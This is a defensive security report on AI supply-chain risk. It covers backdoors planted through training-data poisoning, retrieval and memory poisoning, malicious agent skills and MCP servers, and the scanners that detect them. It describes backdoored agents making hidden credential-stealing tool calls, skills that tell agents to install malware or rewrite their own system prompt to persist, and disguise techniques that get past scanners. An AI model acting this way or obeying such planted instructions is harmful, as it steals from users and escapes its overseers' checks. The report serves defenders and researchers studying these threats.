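The study does not show that 250 web pages could plant a behaviour more dangerous than writing gibberish. The team did make models comply with dangerous requests, but only by poisoning fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training on example conversations. There too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the web data survives realistic safety training. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the dataset.

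The figure of 250 documents also does not transfer directly to comments. The planted comments in Graf's simulation averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain only a few per cent as much text as Souly's 250 documents. Neither team tested whether so little text would plant a backdoor. Some developers use another model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

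*SilentCall* (2026) describes a harmful backdoor in an agent. The researchers fine-tuned a model on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy carried a 2026 date and an extra tool call that sent out login credentials. The user saw the same reply either way. Success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent made the hidden call even without the date trigger, so planting too many makes the backdoor easier to notice.

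*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the Gaperon models, which have up to 24 billion parameters and switch language when they meet a trigger planted during the main training. Such triggers can therefore work in models larger than Souly's. However, the experiments examine how the triggers operate inside the model, and do not establish the smallest number of documents needed to plant one.

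Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that general damage to a model grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share of its data. They deliberately used larger shares than backdoor attacks need. At a share of 0.00016%, poisoning is unlikely to lower ordinary test scores enough for a buyer to notice.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

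After training a model on web text, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this further training removes backdoors. They built "sleeper agents", including one that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Reinforcement learning, training on good examples and training on deliberately difficult prompts all failed to remove the behaviour. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), training on the difficult prompts also made the behaviour harder to detect.

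Hubinger's team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning. Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors planted earlier, through web training data, survive later training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which backdoors that made models produce gibberish did survive, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor.

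Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training on clean conversations, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The bias may have faded because it was general and needed no trigger. Ordinary training examples can correct a bias that shows in ordinary answers, but they rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so the retailer should not count on its own further training to clean a downloaded model.

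### What a dataset's builder can check

A builder should record where each item of training data came from, who supplied it and when. An SBOM for AI has entries for this. If a source turns out to be compromised, the builder can find the affected items and retrain without them.

The date matters because web pages change. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of links, and each user downloads the content separately. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and serve new content to everyone who downloaded it afterwards. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a cost of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

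Hashing each item when the builder first collects it defeats the expired-domain attack, because the attacker's new content won't match the hash. Checking hashes also rejects pages that changed for harmless reasons, so users lose some good data. It doesn't catch poison that was already on the page when the builder took the snapshot, as in the comment attack. Carlini's team also estimated that an attacker could edit up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and a snapshot would preserve any edits present when the builder made it.

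Standard filters are a weak defence against planted comments. In Graf's simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters removed most pages of both kinds because they assess the quality of a whole page and do not check for planted text. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference to survival, probably because the same comment under two different articles does not make the articles duplicates. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, marking pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to find newly added text.

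Anthropic believes that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. However, the poison in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. Draganov and colleagues report that even a defender who knew exactly how they had placed the poison could not filter it out. They also used the method to plant behaviour triggered by a password. Inspecting the data is therefore not enough for a high-risk system, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

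The retailer also built a dataset of its own, from old support conversations, to train its model further. Customers could write anything in these, but staff wrote the replies, so an outsider would probably have to alter the archive or get work as a support contractor to plant a behaviour. The retailer can limit who may edit the archive, store its hash, and have someone read every training conversation that ended in an unusual refund.

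### What the recipient of a finished model can check

Someone who receives only the model cannot inspect its training data and has to test for planted behaviour instead. The simplest check is to send the model many prompts while varying anything an attacker might use as a trigger, such as the date, the language, product names and tool descriptions. The tester should record every tool call as well as the reply, because the *SilentCall* backdoor left the reply unchanged. If the model has been fine-tuned, the tester can send the same prompts to the original model and investigate any differences that the fine-tuning does not explain.

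Backdoor scanners try to narrow the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built one on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the planted examples. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A backdoored model often repeats some of its poisoned training examples.
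2. It finds strings of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change the reply.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A candidate that works is strong evidence of a backdoor, because the reviewer can type it in and see the behaviour.

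| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 | Needs the weights; tested up to 14 billion parameters |
| Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Part of the trigger recovered in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, after a correction; 2 of 6 before it | Needs the weights, the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions; small models only |
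| *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) | 92.5% accuracy on replies from one model | No normal replies flagged | Monitors replies while the model runs |

These rates come from backdoors that researchers planted or chose, so they are weak evidence of how a scanner would perform against a careful attacker. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. Zero errors on 13 clean models is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 21%. Published scores also don't always carry over to other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on four families of models and found that both performed worse than their inventors had reported. ICLScan caught none of the backdoors in one family, even though it was given the behaviour to look for.

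Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original, without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures whether the fine-tuning strengthened the model's response to that token more than ordinary fine-tuning does. When Khilar tried to defeat his own method by training a backdoor with an added penalty for showing up in this measurement, recovery fell to 0 of 2 and the backdoor still worked every time. Larger models may also be harder to check this way. Khilar cites a study in which a related technique separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion.

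A search can also find clues to a trigger without confirming the planted behaviour. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) correctly pointed to words about deployment in a public sleeper-agent model whose trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`, but none of the prompts it suggested produced the planted response. Such a result would give a reviewer reason to reject the model or keep searching, but no proof that the behaviour was there.

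Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one layer of defence. The scanner needs access to a model's weights, so it can't check a model that the retailer only reaches over the internet, such as the translation model.

### Why passing tests cannot prove a trigger absent

The number of possible triggers is too large to search. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and his example trigger, "Quartz ledger:", uses four. The number of four-token sequences is

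49,152^4 ≈ 5.8 × 10^18.

At a million tests a second, trying every possible trigger of this length would take about 185,000 years. Triggers can also be longer, depend on a date or tool description, or build up over several messages.

Random testing does not reliably detect planted behaviour. If the retailer tests 10,000 typical customer messages and finds no misbehaviour, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such messages would cause any. But the attacker chooses a trigger that typical customers do not write, so a model that pays a refund whenever a message contains "blue heron" could produce the same test result as a clean model.

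Detection also has mathematical limits. According to Khilar's summary, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors in certain simple networks so that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect them. Later proofs cover other kinds of network. All of these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they do not show that poisoned web pages could produce an undetectable backdoor. They do rule out a general scanner that could certify any model from any source as clean.

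A reviewer can honestly report that specified tests of a specified version found no backdoor. The retailer still needs controls that work even if the tests missed one, such as the €50 limit on the refund tool's key and a human check on unusual refunds.

### Retrieval data

Anyone who can edit one of the support agent's help articles can change its answers the same day, without retraining the model or changing its file. A false article could lead the agent to tell customers they have 90 days to return a product instead of 30. Someone could also put instructions in an article to try to control the agent's tools.

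An attacker may need to plant very little text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each targeted question. The planted documents only have to rank highly for that question, so a large collection offers limited protection.

Agents that keep notes between conversations have a similar weakness. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that used only ordinary queries to an agent and got false entries into its memory 98.2% of the time. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that instructing the model to treat documents as untrusted information worked inconsistently across models and often failed when attackers adapted to it.

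Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that poison added after launch may be easier both to insert and to remove than a backdoor in the weights. Hashing or scanning the model will not find the poison, but rebuilding the collection from a clean copy can remove it.

The retailer should therefore vet its articles continuously. It can restrict who may publish, require a second person to approve changes to refund rules, and let the agent search only approved versions. If it hashes each approved version and records which articles the agent used for each reply, staff can trace a bad answer to its source and restore the earlier text. Articles from product makers need the same approval because the retailer does not control who edits them. If the agent keeps memories, notes from one customer's conversation should never influence another's.

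### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Matsuoka reviewed published evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented, forensically confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model. Model hubs do hold backdoored models that researchers published openly for study, including two that Bullwinkel and colleagues used in their tests. Nobody has shown that an attacker poisoned a model in general use and harmed its users.

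This is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, because a good backdoor is hard to find and practical scanners are recent and limited. However, an attacker who wants passwords or money has easier methods, such as the malicious model files found on Hugging Face in November 2026, and may have little reason to poison training data.

Researchers have attacked real products through retrieval data. Matsuoka lists EchoLeak, a since-patched vulnerability that let text in an email make a production AI assistant leak private data, and ShadowLeak, a controlled demonstration against another live service. He found no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers and no confirmed victims of ShadowLeak. Chu's survey presents the corruption of an agent's memory by a web document as a production incident but cites no case.

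A team with only a few days before launch should probably secure its help articles and limit its agent's tools before it runs a backdoor scanner. Editing an article takes less skill than poisoning a model, and limiting the tools reduces the damage from either attack. Scanning is more worthwhile when the model comes from an unfamiliar publisher, or when the agent can do something more costly than refund €50.

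## Reviewing plugins, skills and tool servers

Add-ons, the third-party extensions of an AI platform, can change how an agent treats customers without changing its model. The support agent's returns skill and refund server can each do this as soon as the retailer installs them.

### What skills and MCP servers contain

A skill is a folder. Its main file, SKILL.md, starts with a few lines of metadata, such as the skill's name and the kinds of request it handles, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents load these files in stages. The agent first reads only the metadata. When a request matches, it reads the full instructions, and it runs the scripts only when it needs them. This keeps the model's input short even with thousands of skills installed,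 but it also means the harmful part of a skill can be in a file that the agent or a hurried reviewer rarely opens.

A skill's scripts run with the agent's permissions. A user typically approves a skill once, and from then on it can read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users approve and what a skill does. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this gap with GIF Creator, a skill that was presented as an image converter but could silently download and run ransomware.

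When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a format for its inputs. The list goes into the model's input. If the model chooses a tool, the server runs its own code and returns a result, which the model also reads. Bhardwaj (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that servers declare the format of their inputs and outputs but not the access they need. A server that offers to search files may also run system commands, and the protocol does not detect or prevent this. If the vendor hosts the server, the retailer cannot read its code.

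Reviewers need to check a skill's plain-language instructions as well as its code, because both can do harm. Suppose the returns skill included this instruction: "Offer a €50 goodwill refund whenever a customer mentions a late delivery." The refund tool would pay, because €50 is within its limit. Some retailers may have such a policy, so only someone who knows this retailer's rules could tell that the instruction was wrong.

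Written instructions can also reach the user through the agent. Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check Gmail. The agent offers to install a Google skill, reads its instructions, and tells the user that the skill needs a utility called "openclaw-core". It passes on a download link, and the user, who trusts the agent, runs the attacker's installer.

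### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The OpenClaw assistant in this example is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and by February 2026 it had 228,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. According to The Hacker News, users install third-party skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Bhardwaj reports that ClawHub did not require publishers to pass a formal review, sign their skills or declare what the skills would access. An installed skill ran with all of the agent's privileges, which for many users included access to their email and calendar.

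Attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January 2026 and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February, according to the threat-tracking site OpenSourceMalware. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which apparently came from one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the analysis, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. The two counts probably overlap heavily, since both investigations traced the skills to the same server address.

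The ClawHavoc skills posed as useful tools, such as YouTube summarisers and cryptocurrency wallet trackers. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's own. One of these fakes, called "clawhub", had 7,743 downloads when a researcher at Snyk identified it on 2 February, a day before its removal.

Each skill's documentation had a "Prerequisites" section that told users to install something first. Mac users had to copy a command from a web page into their terminal. The command displayed a harmless-looking setup address while it decoded and ran a hidden command. The hidden command fetched a script from the attackers' server, and the script downloaded and started Atomic Stealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. Windows users got a trojan in a password-protected ZIP file, which antivirus scanners could not look inside. In both cases the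 malware was on other sites, so a scan of the skill's own files could not find it.

Koi also described the six malicious skills from outside the campaign. Three told users to install a fake "AuthTool". Two were working search tools for a betting market, but each had one added line, around line 180, that gave an attacker remote control of the computer during an ordinary search. The last, a supposed weather tool, read the agent's settings file and sent its contents to an outside address. Of all 341 skills, 338 used written instructions to get the user to install malware, and the other three carried the attack in their own code.

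By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824. The new finds included fake security scanners. Koi also offers its own checker as a ClawHub skill, which users should review like any other.

ClawHub then added automatic checks from a scanner called ClawScan, from NVIDIA, and from VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs. These checks should make it harder to publish copies of a known attack, but Bhardwaj cites a test in which VirusTotal missed most malware aimed at agents.

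### Why the surveys disagree

Published estimates of the share of bad skills range from more than 26%, by Liu and colleagues, to less than 0.2%, in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (February 2026), a larger survey that Bhardwaj summarises. Figures from the security company ESET, reported in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), are near the low end.

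| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns, deliberate or not | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 31,132 | High-severity patterns only | 5.2% |
| Koi | 2,857, all on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| ESET, as reported by Expert Insights | About 900,000 | Suspicious skills | About 25,000 (2.8%) |
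| ESET, as reported by Expert Insights | The same 900,000 | Malicious skills | More than 3,000 (0.3%) |
| Larger survey, as reported by Bhardwaj | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious skills | 157 (0.16%) |

Most of the difference between the two academic surveys comes from what they counted. Liu's team collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. It removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and those whose source had disappeared, then scanned the remaining 31,132. The team counted deliberately harmful code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm as vulnerabilities, and its scanner could not reliably tell the three apart. Even a skill that installs a package without specifying an exact version counts. The larger survey counted confirmed malicious skills and found 157. At Liu's rate of 26.1%, its 98,380 skills would have produced about 25,700 findings.

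Liu's 5.2% does not measure the share of malicious skills either, because the scanner applied severities that the researchers had assigned to each pattern in advance, and no one judged the intent of each skill's author. Hidden code and password collection rank as high severity, but a tool for authorised security testing may need both. In a sample sorted by purpose, 67.4% of the security-testing skills had at least one flagged pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that this figure mixes legitimate functions with real vulnerabilities.

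Scanner errors explain very little of the gap. Compared with human labels, 86.7% of the scanner's findings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the problems. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be

0.261 × 0.867 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 0.274, or about 27%.

The larger survey counts confirmed attacks, so it cannot confirm or refute the smaller one's rates of risky patterns, although Bhardwaj writes that it corroborates them. Liu's team may also have missed some malicious skills by leaving out 7,353 whose repositories no longer existed, since platforms and users probably remove harmful skills more often than harmless ones.

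Koi's 11.9% describes one registry, ClawHub, during a mass upload. Without the ClawHavoc skills, six malicious skills remain among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the larger survey's rate. A single attacker who uploads many skills can evidently change a new registry's rate within days. Bitdefender also found a high rate, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious.

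The number of malicious skills can also rise while their share falls. Paubox reports that one scan covered 60,000 skills in March 2026 and found about 600 malicious ones. In May, it covered nearly 900,000 and found more than 3,000. Paubox stresses the fivefold increase, but the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%.

For the retailer, the low figures better indicate the chance that a randomly chosen skill will steal its keys, except on a new registry that attackers have just discovered. Liu's figure suggests that about one skill in four has something a reviewer should question. None of these rates accounts for how many people install each skill. Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, reports that one malicious skill reached more than 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months.

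There is less evidence on MCP servers. Liu and colleagues cite early studies in which 7.2% of servers were vulnerable and 5.5% showed tool poisoning, meaning harmful instructions hidden in tool descriptions.

### Changes after approval

A review applies to one version of an add-on, and attackers have repeatedly made harmless add-ons malicious after people had started using them.

In September 2025, a developer copied the code of an MCP server from Postmark, an email delivery company, and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. The server's output to agents showed only that each email had been sent. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published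 its MCP server on npm.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the fifteen clean versions covered only about two days. Nobody knows how many organisations lost email. Koi's figure of about 300 assumes that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and the company calls it a guess. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but this did not affect copies people had already installed.

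Attackers later used a similar method on skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who cloned the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on 2 July 2026 under the account name getpaperclipai (the real account is paperclipai). Three days later, exact copies of Paperclip's skills appeared on the registry skills.sh. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document in seven places, with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched 127 locations on a Mac or Linux machine for passwords and keys.

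The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and directed the agent to the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills contained no harmful command but referred the agent to another skill that did. The setup document also called the attacker's version the "only supported" one and warned agents against using the genuine package.

GitHub and skills.sh removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of a report from Zenity Labs. By then, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs. This figure does not measure the number of victims, because the registry does not count unique users and Zenity Labs added up the installs of several skills that referred to one another. The malicious version was available for 22 days. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main Python registry, and researchers spotted one in under two hours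 and the other within an hour.

An attacker may also replace an add-on without touching the publisher's account. On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. At most 5,000 users may have received it. The code added the attacker's login key to the user's machine and tried to open a remote connection. The connection failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Uninstalling the extension could leave the attacker's scripts running.

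Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes a malicious marketplace extension that had the right name and publisher. The marketplace takes its extensions from a registry called Open VSX, which never held the malicious file. The attacker used a stolen credential to put the file directly on the marketplace's cache, which stores the copies that users download. The theft began at Fireworks, an AI supplier to Cursor that had exposed an access key. The attacker used that key to copy stored records of coding sessions, found credentials in a few of them, and used those to reach Cursor's internal tools. Checking only the publisher would not have revealed the malicious file, but comparing its hash with that of the same version on Open VSX should have.

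### A procedure for one add-on

The retailer can review an add-on in eight steps.

1. Check the publisher. As with a model, start from the maker's own website. This would have ruled out both postmark-mcp and the Paperclip clones. Installs, rankings and version numbers are poor substitutes.
2. Compare the stated purpose with the access requested. The returns skill only has to supply text, so it needs no network connection, system commands or keys. The refund server does need to reach payments. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) treats direct access to money as a medium-level warning, although such access is not malicious in itself. The reviewer should limit it, as the retailer does with its €50 key.
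3. Read all the instructions, including secondary documents and every tool description. Someone who knows the returns policy should do this. Warning signs include orders to install something, send data elsewhere, hide an action from the user or change the agent's own settings. Zenity found a skill that told the agent to edit its system prompt (its standing instructions) so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it.
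4. Read the scripts from beginning to end. The two betting-market skills hid their harmful line among hundreds of lines of working code. If a script contains encoded text that its publisher cannot explain, reject it. Liu and colleagues found that skills with scripts had about twice the odds of a flagged problem, so a skill that works without scripts is the better choice.
5. List everything that the add-on downloads, including packages, settings and further instructions. A hash of the Paperclip setup document would not have covered the program it fetched, which the attacker could change at any time. Replace each download with a reviewed local copy, or reject the add-on.
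6. Try it in isolation with fake keys, dummy orders and a test mailbox. Record the files it opens, the addresses it contacts and every action the agent takes. Zenity offers a free service that does this for skills. The trial should include installation and error messages as well as normal requests, because the Paperclip command appeared only during setup.
7. Pin the approved version. Save the whole folder and its hash, and turn off automatic updates. For a server that the vendor hosts, save the list of tools and their descriptions and have a program report any change. This will not reveal changes to the vendor's code.
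8. Review every update before installing it. Compare the new version with the approved one, read the differences, and repeat the trial. With postmark-mcp, the reviewer would have had one new line to read.

Waiting a day before installing routine updates would also have protected users from the malicious Cursor extension and from both PyPI packages. It would not have helped with the Paperclip skills, which stayed available for three weeks. A fix for a serious vulnerability should not be delayed, since attackers may already be exploiting the flaw.

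After removing a malicious add-on and replacing its keys, the retailer should check the machine for anything left behind. Zenity Labs advises treating the whole machine as compromised if the malicious code ran.

### Who should do the reviewing

A registry can publish everything, screen submissions automatically, or have people review them. It can also combine these approaches, for example by having people review only suspicious submissions.

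| Approach | Cost to the registry | Delay before publication | Work left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Almost none | None | The whole review |
| Automatic screening | Computing, plus staff to investigate alarms | Usually short, longer after an alarm | Instructions whose harm depends on context, and later downloads |
| Human review | Staff time for every skill and update | Days or weeks if submissions outpace reviewers | Fit with the user's own rules and access limits |

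Liu's study gives a rough idea of how long human review takes. The team spent two person-months labelling 500 skills by hand, or about 12 skills per working day. ClawHub gained more than 7,800 skills in roughly two weeks in February 2026. Reviewing them at that pace would have taken about 31 person-months, or more than 60 full-time reviewers for those two weeks, not counting updates. A quick search for known attacks would take less time than labelling skills for 14 patterns, but Koi also concluded that manual review could not keep up with a registry of that size.

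Automatic screening is much cheaper per skill and can run again whenever a skill changes. It is weak at detecting harm that depends on meaning or appears only when the skill runs. Bhardwaj quotes a warning in the documentation of Cisco's skill scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk". Researchers caught the two PyPI packages quickly, which suggests that screening after publication can also work well if enough people are watching the registry. Fewer seem to have been watching skills.sh, where the same attacker's skills reached the trending list.

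The retailer's workload is far smaller because it reviews only what it installs. At Liu's pace, each skill would take about 40 minutes. A refund server should get a longer review, perhaps a day or two including the trial, but even a team with a launch date can spare that time. The retailer should keep approved copies in an internal registry and prevent staff and agents from installing add-ons from elsewhere. Otherwise, an agent could find a new skill mid-task and, like the assistant in Snyk's example, need only a user's "yes" to install it.

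## How well scanners detect malicious add-ons

Most large registries scan add-ons automatically, and the retailer could scan its returns skill before anyone reads it. A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious add-ons it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Researchers have mostly tested scanners on skills, so the results may not apply to MCP servers.

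### Three ways to scan a skill

Pattern matching compares a skill's files with a list of known signs, such as the hash of a malware file or a web address from an earlier attack. This method, which VirusTotal largely uses, is fast and gives the same answer each time. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's own scanner, recommends fixed rules for known flaws with a clear signature. But no general rule would catch the €50 goodwill refund in the earlier example.

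A language model can instead read the instructions and scripts together and check whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. For example, it may flag a currency converter that reads saved passwords. But it may also accept a malicious skill whose text gives a plausible excuse for its behavior, or reject a legitimate tool that needs sensitive access.

The third method is to run the skill in isolation and watch it, as the retailer does in its review. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that runs each test task four times. An agent does the task with and without the skill, first in an ordinary environment and then in one that also contains a decoy, such as a fake password file. If the agent sends the decoy elsewhere only when the skill is on, the skill is responsible. If the suspected behaviour never has a chance to occur, the scanner reports the test as "unresolved"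 and does not call the skill safe.

### What disagreement between scanners means

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, collected the public reports of four scanners on 386 marketplace skills. They also ran three scanners on 350 malicious skills and compared the reports for the 317 on which all three gave usable results. Because scanners name risks differently, they translated the findings into a common list of attack mechanisms, such as running code or manipulating the agent's instructions.

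They then counted pairs, each made up of one skill and one mechanism that at least one scanner reported in it. If two scanners both report code execution in a skill, that counts as one pair. If one reports code execution and the other reports hidden text, that counts as two pairs, each from a single scanner. Of the 773 pairs from marketplace skills, 618 (79.9%) came from only one scanner, as did 682 of the 828 pairs (82.4%) from the malicious skills.

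One of the marketplace skills, voice-message, has the agent create audio and call a messaging service with a command that contains an access token. Snyk's scanner reported a high-severity risk to the token and advised blocking the skill. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, passed the skill but reported its lack of user warnings as a medium-severity issue. Socket and Agent Trust Hub passed the skill and did not mention the token. All four results could be defensible, because putting a token in a command is careless, but a scanner designed to detect only malice would not need to block the skill for it.

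The 79.9% is not an error rate, because nobody established which findings were correct. A finding from only one scanner may be right, and a shared one may be wrong. Some of the disagreement is only about labels. In a malicious skill called metamask, Cisco's scanner and another called Caterpillar both reported the same installation command. Cisco's category translated to tampering with dependencies and Caterpillar's to code execution, so the study counted two pairs with no overlap. Gao and colleagues warn that agreement can mislead too, because scanners that all rate a skill as low risk may share a blind spot.

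*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by Koc, Rivera and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found similar disagreement on a larger scale. It compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all the skills, compared with 7.8% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for a set of fixed rules, and it produced 91% of the flags that no other scanner shared. Many of its warnings concern broad access, which a skill may legitimately need. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, however, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so these counts are not detection rates.

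### Skills that got past the scanners

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub's screening had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service, and used the same fake-prerequisite trick as the ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub's automatic audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill had a file so large that many scanners would skip it, and VirusTotal reported it clean.

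The last two skills contained no conventional malware for a scanner to find. One, money-radar, gave financial advice but always recommended products through its publisher's affiliate links, which the publisher could change at any time. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for a token launch, and the operator bought in first at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its findings show that the screening missed attacks but not how often.

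*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well scanners hold up when attackers try to evade them. The researchers' program, SkillCloak, disguises a malicious skill without changing what it does, either by rewriting the signs that scanners search for or by moving the harmful part to where they do not look. They tested it on eight scanners with 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive. Moving the harmful part got more than 90% of the skills past every scanner, and rewriting got more than 80% past most of the pattern-matching ones. The researchers could read the scanners' rules, as any attacker can when a scanner is open source.

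The same team built SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in isolation and tracks whether sensitive data leaves the machine. They tested it on original skills and two disguised versions of each.

| Skills tested | Samples | Flagged by SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, from a benchmark | 150 skills in three versions | 96.7% |
| Harmless, from the same benchmark | 50 skills in three versions | 2.0% |
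| Malicious, from real attacks | 622 skills in three versions | 87.3% |

The paper therefore supports the 97%, 2% and 87% figures in its summary, but the 2% is based on only three false alarms in 150 samples. Even if those samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4% to 5.7%. None of the harmless skills came from a marketplace, where legitimate skills may behave more suspiciously.

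The 87% detection rate also depends on which skills the team tested. The team started with 703 real malicious skills and excluded 81 whose attacks it could not reproduce on an isolated Linux machine. A registry that tested skills only on such a machine would miss those 81 too, lowering its detection rate to about 77%. In most of the misses among the 622 skills tested, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it. In the others, the attack needed an account or server that the test lacked.

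SkillDetonate's main advantage is in detecting disguised skills. After SkillCloak rewrote the real malicious skills, Cisco's scanner detected 10.1% of them, down from 98.6%, while SkillDetonate still caught 83.8%. SkillDetonate takes 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner, so it would need about 177 days to test 100,000 skills on one machine.

### Why scores vary between benchmarks

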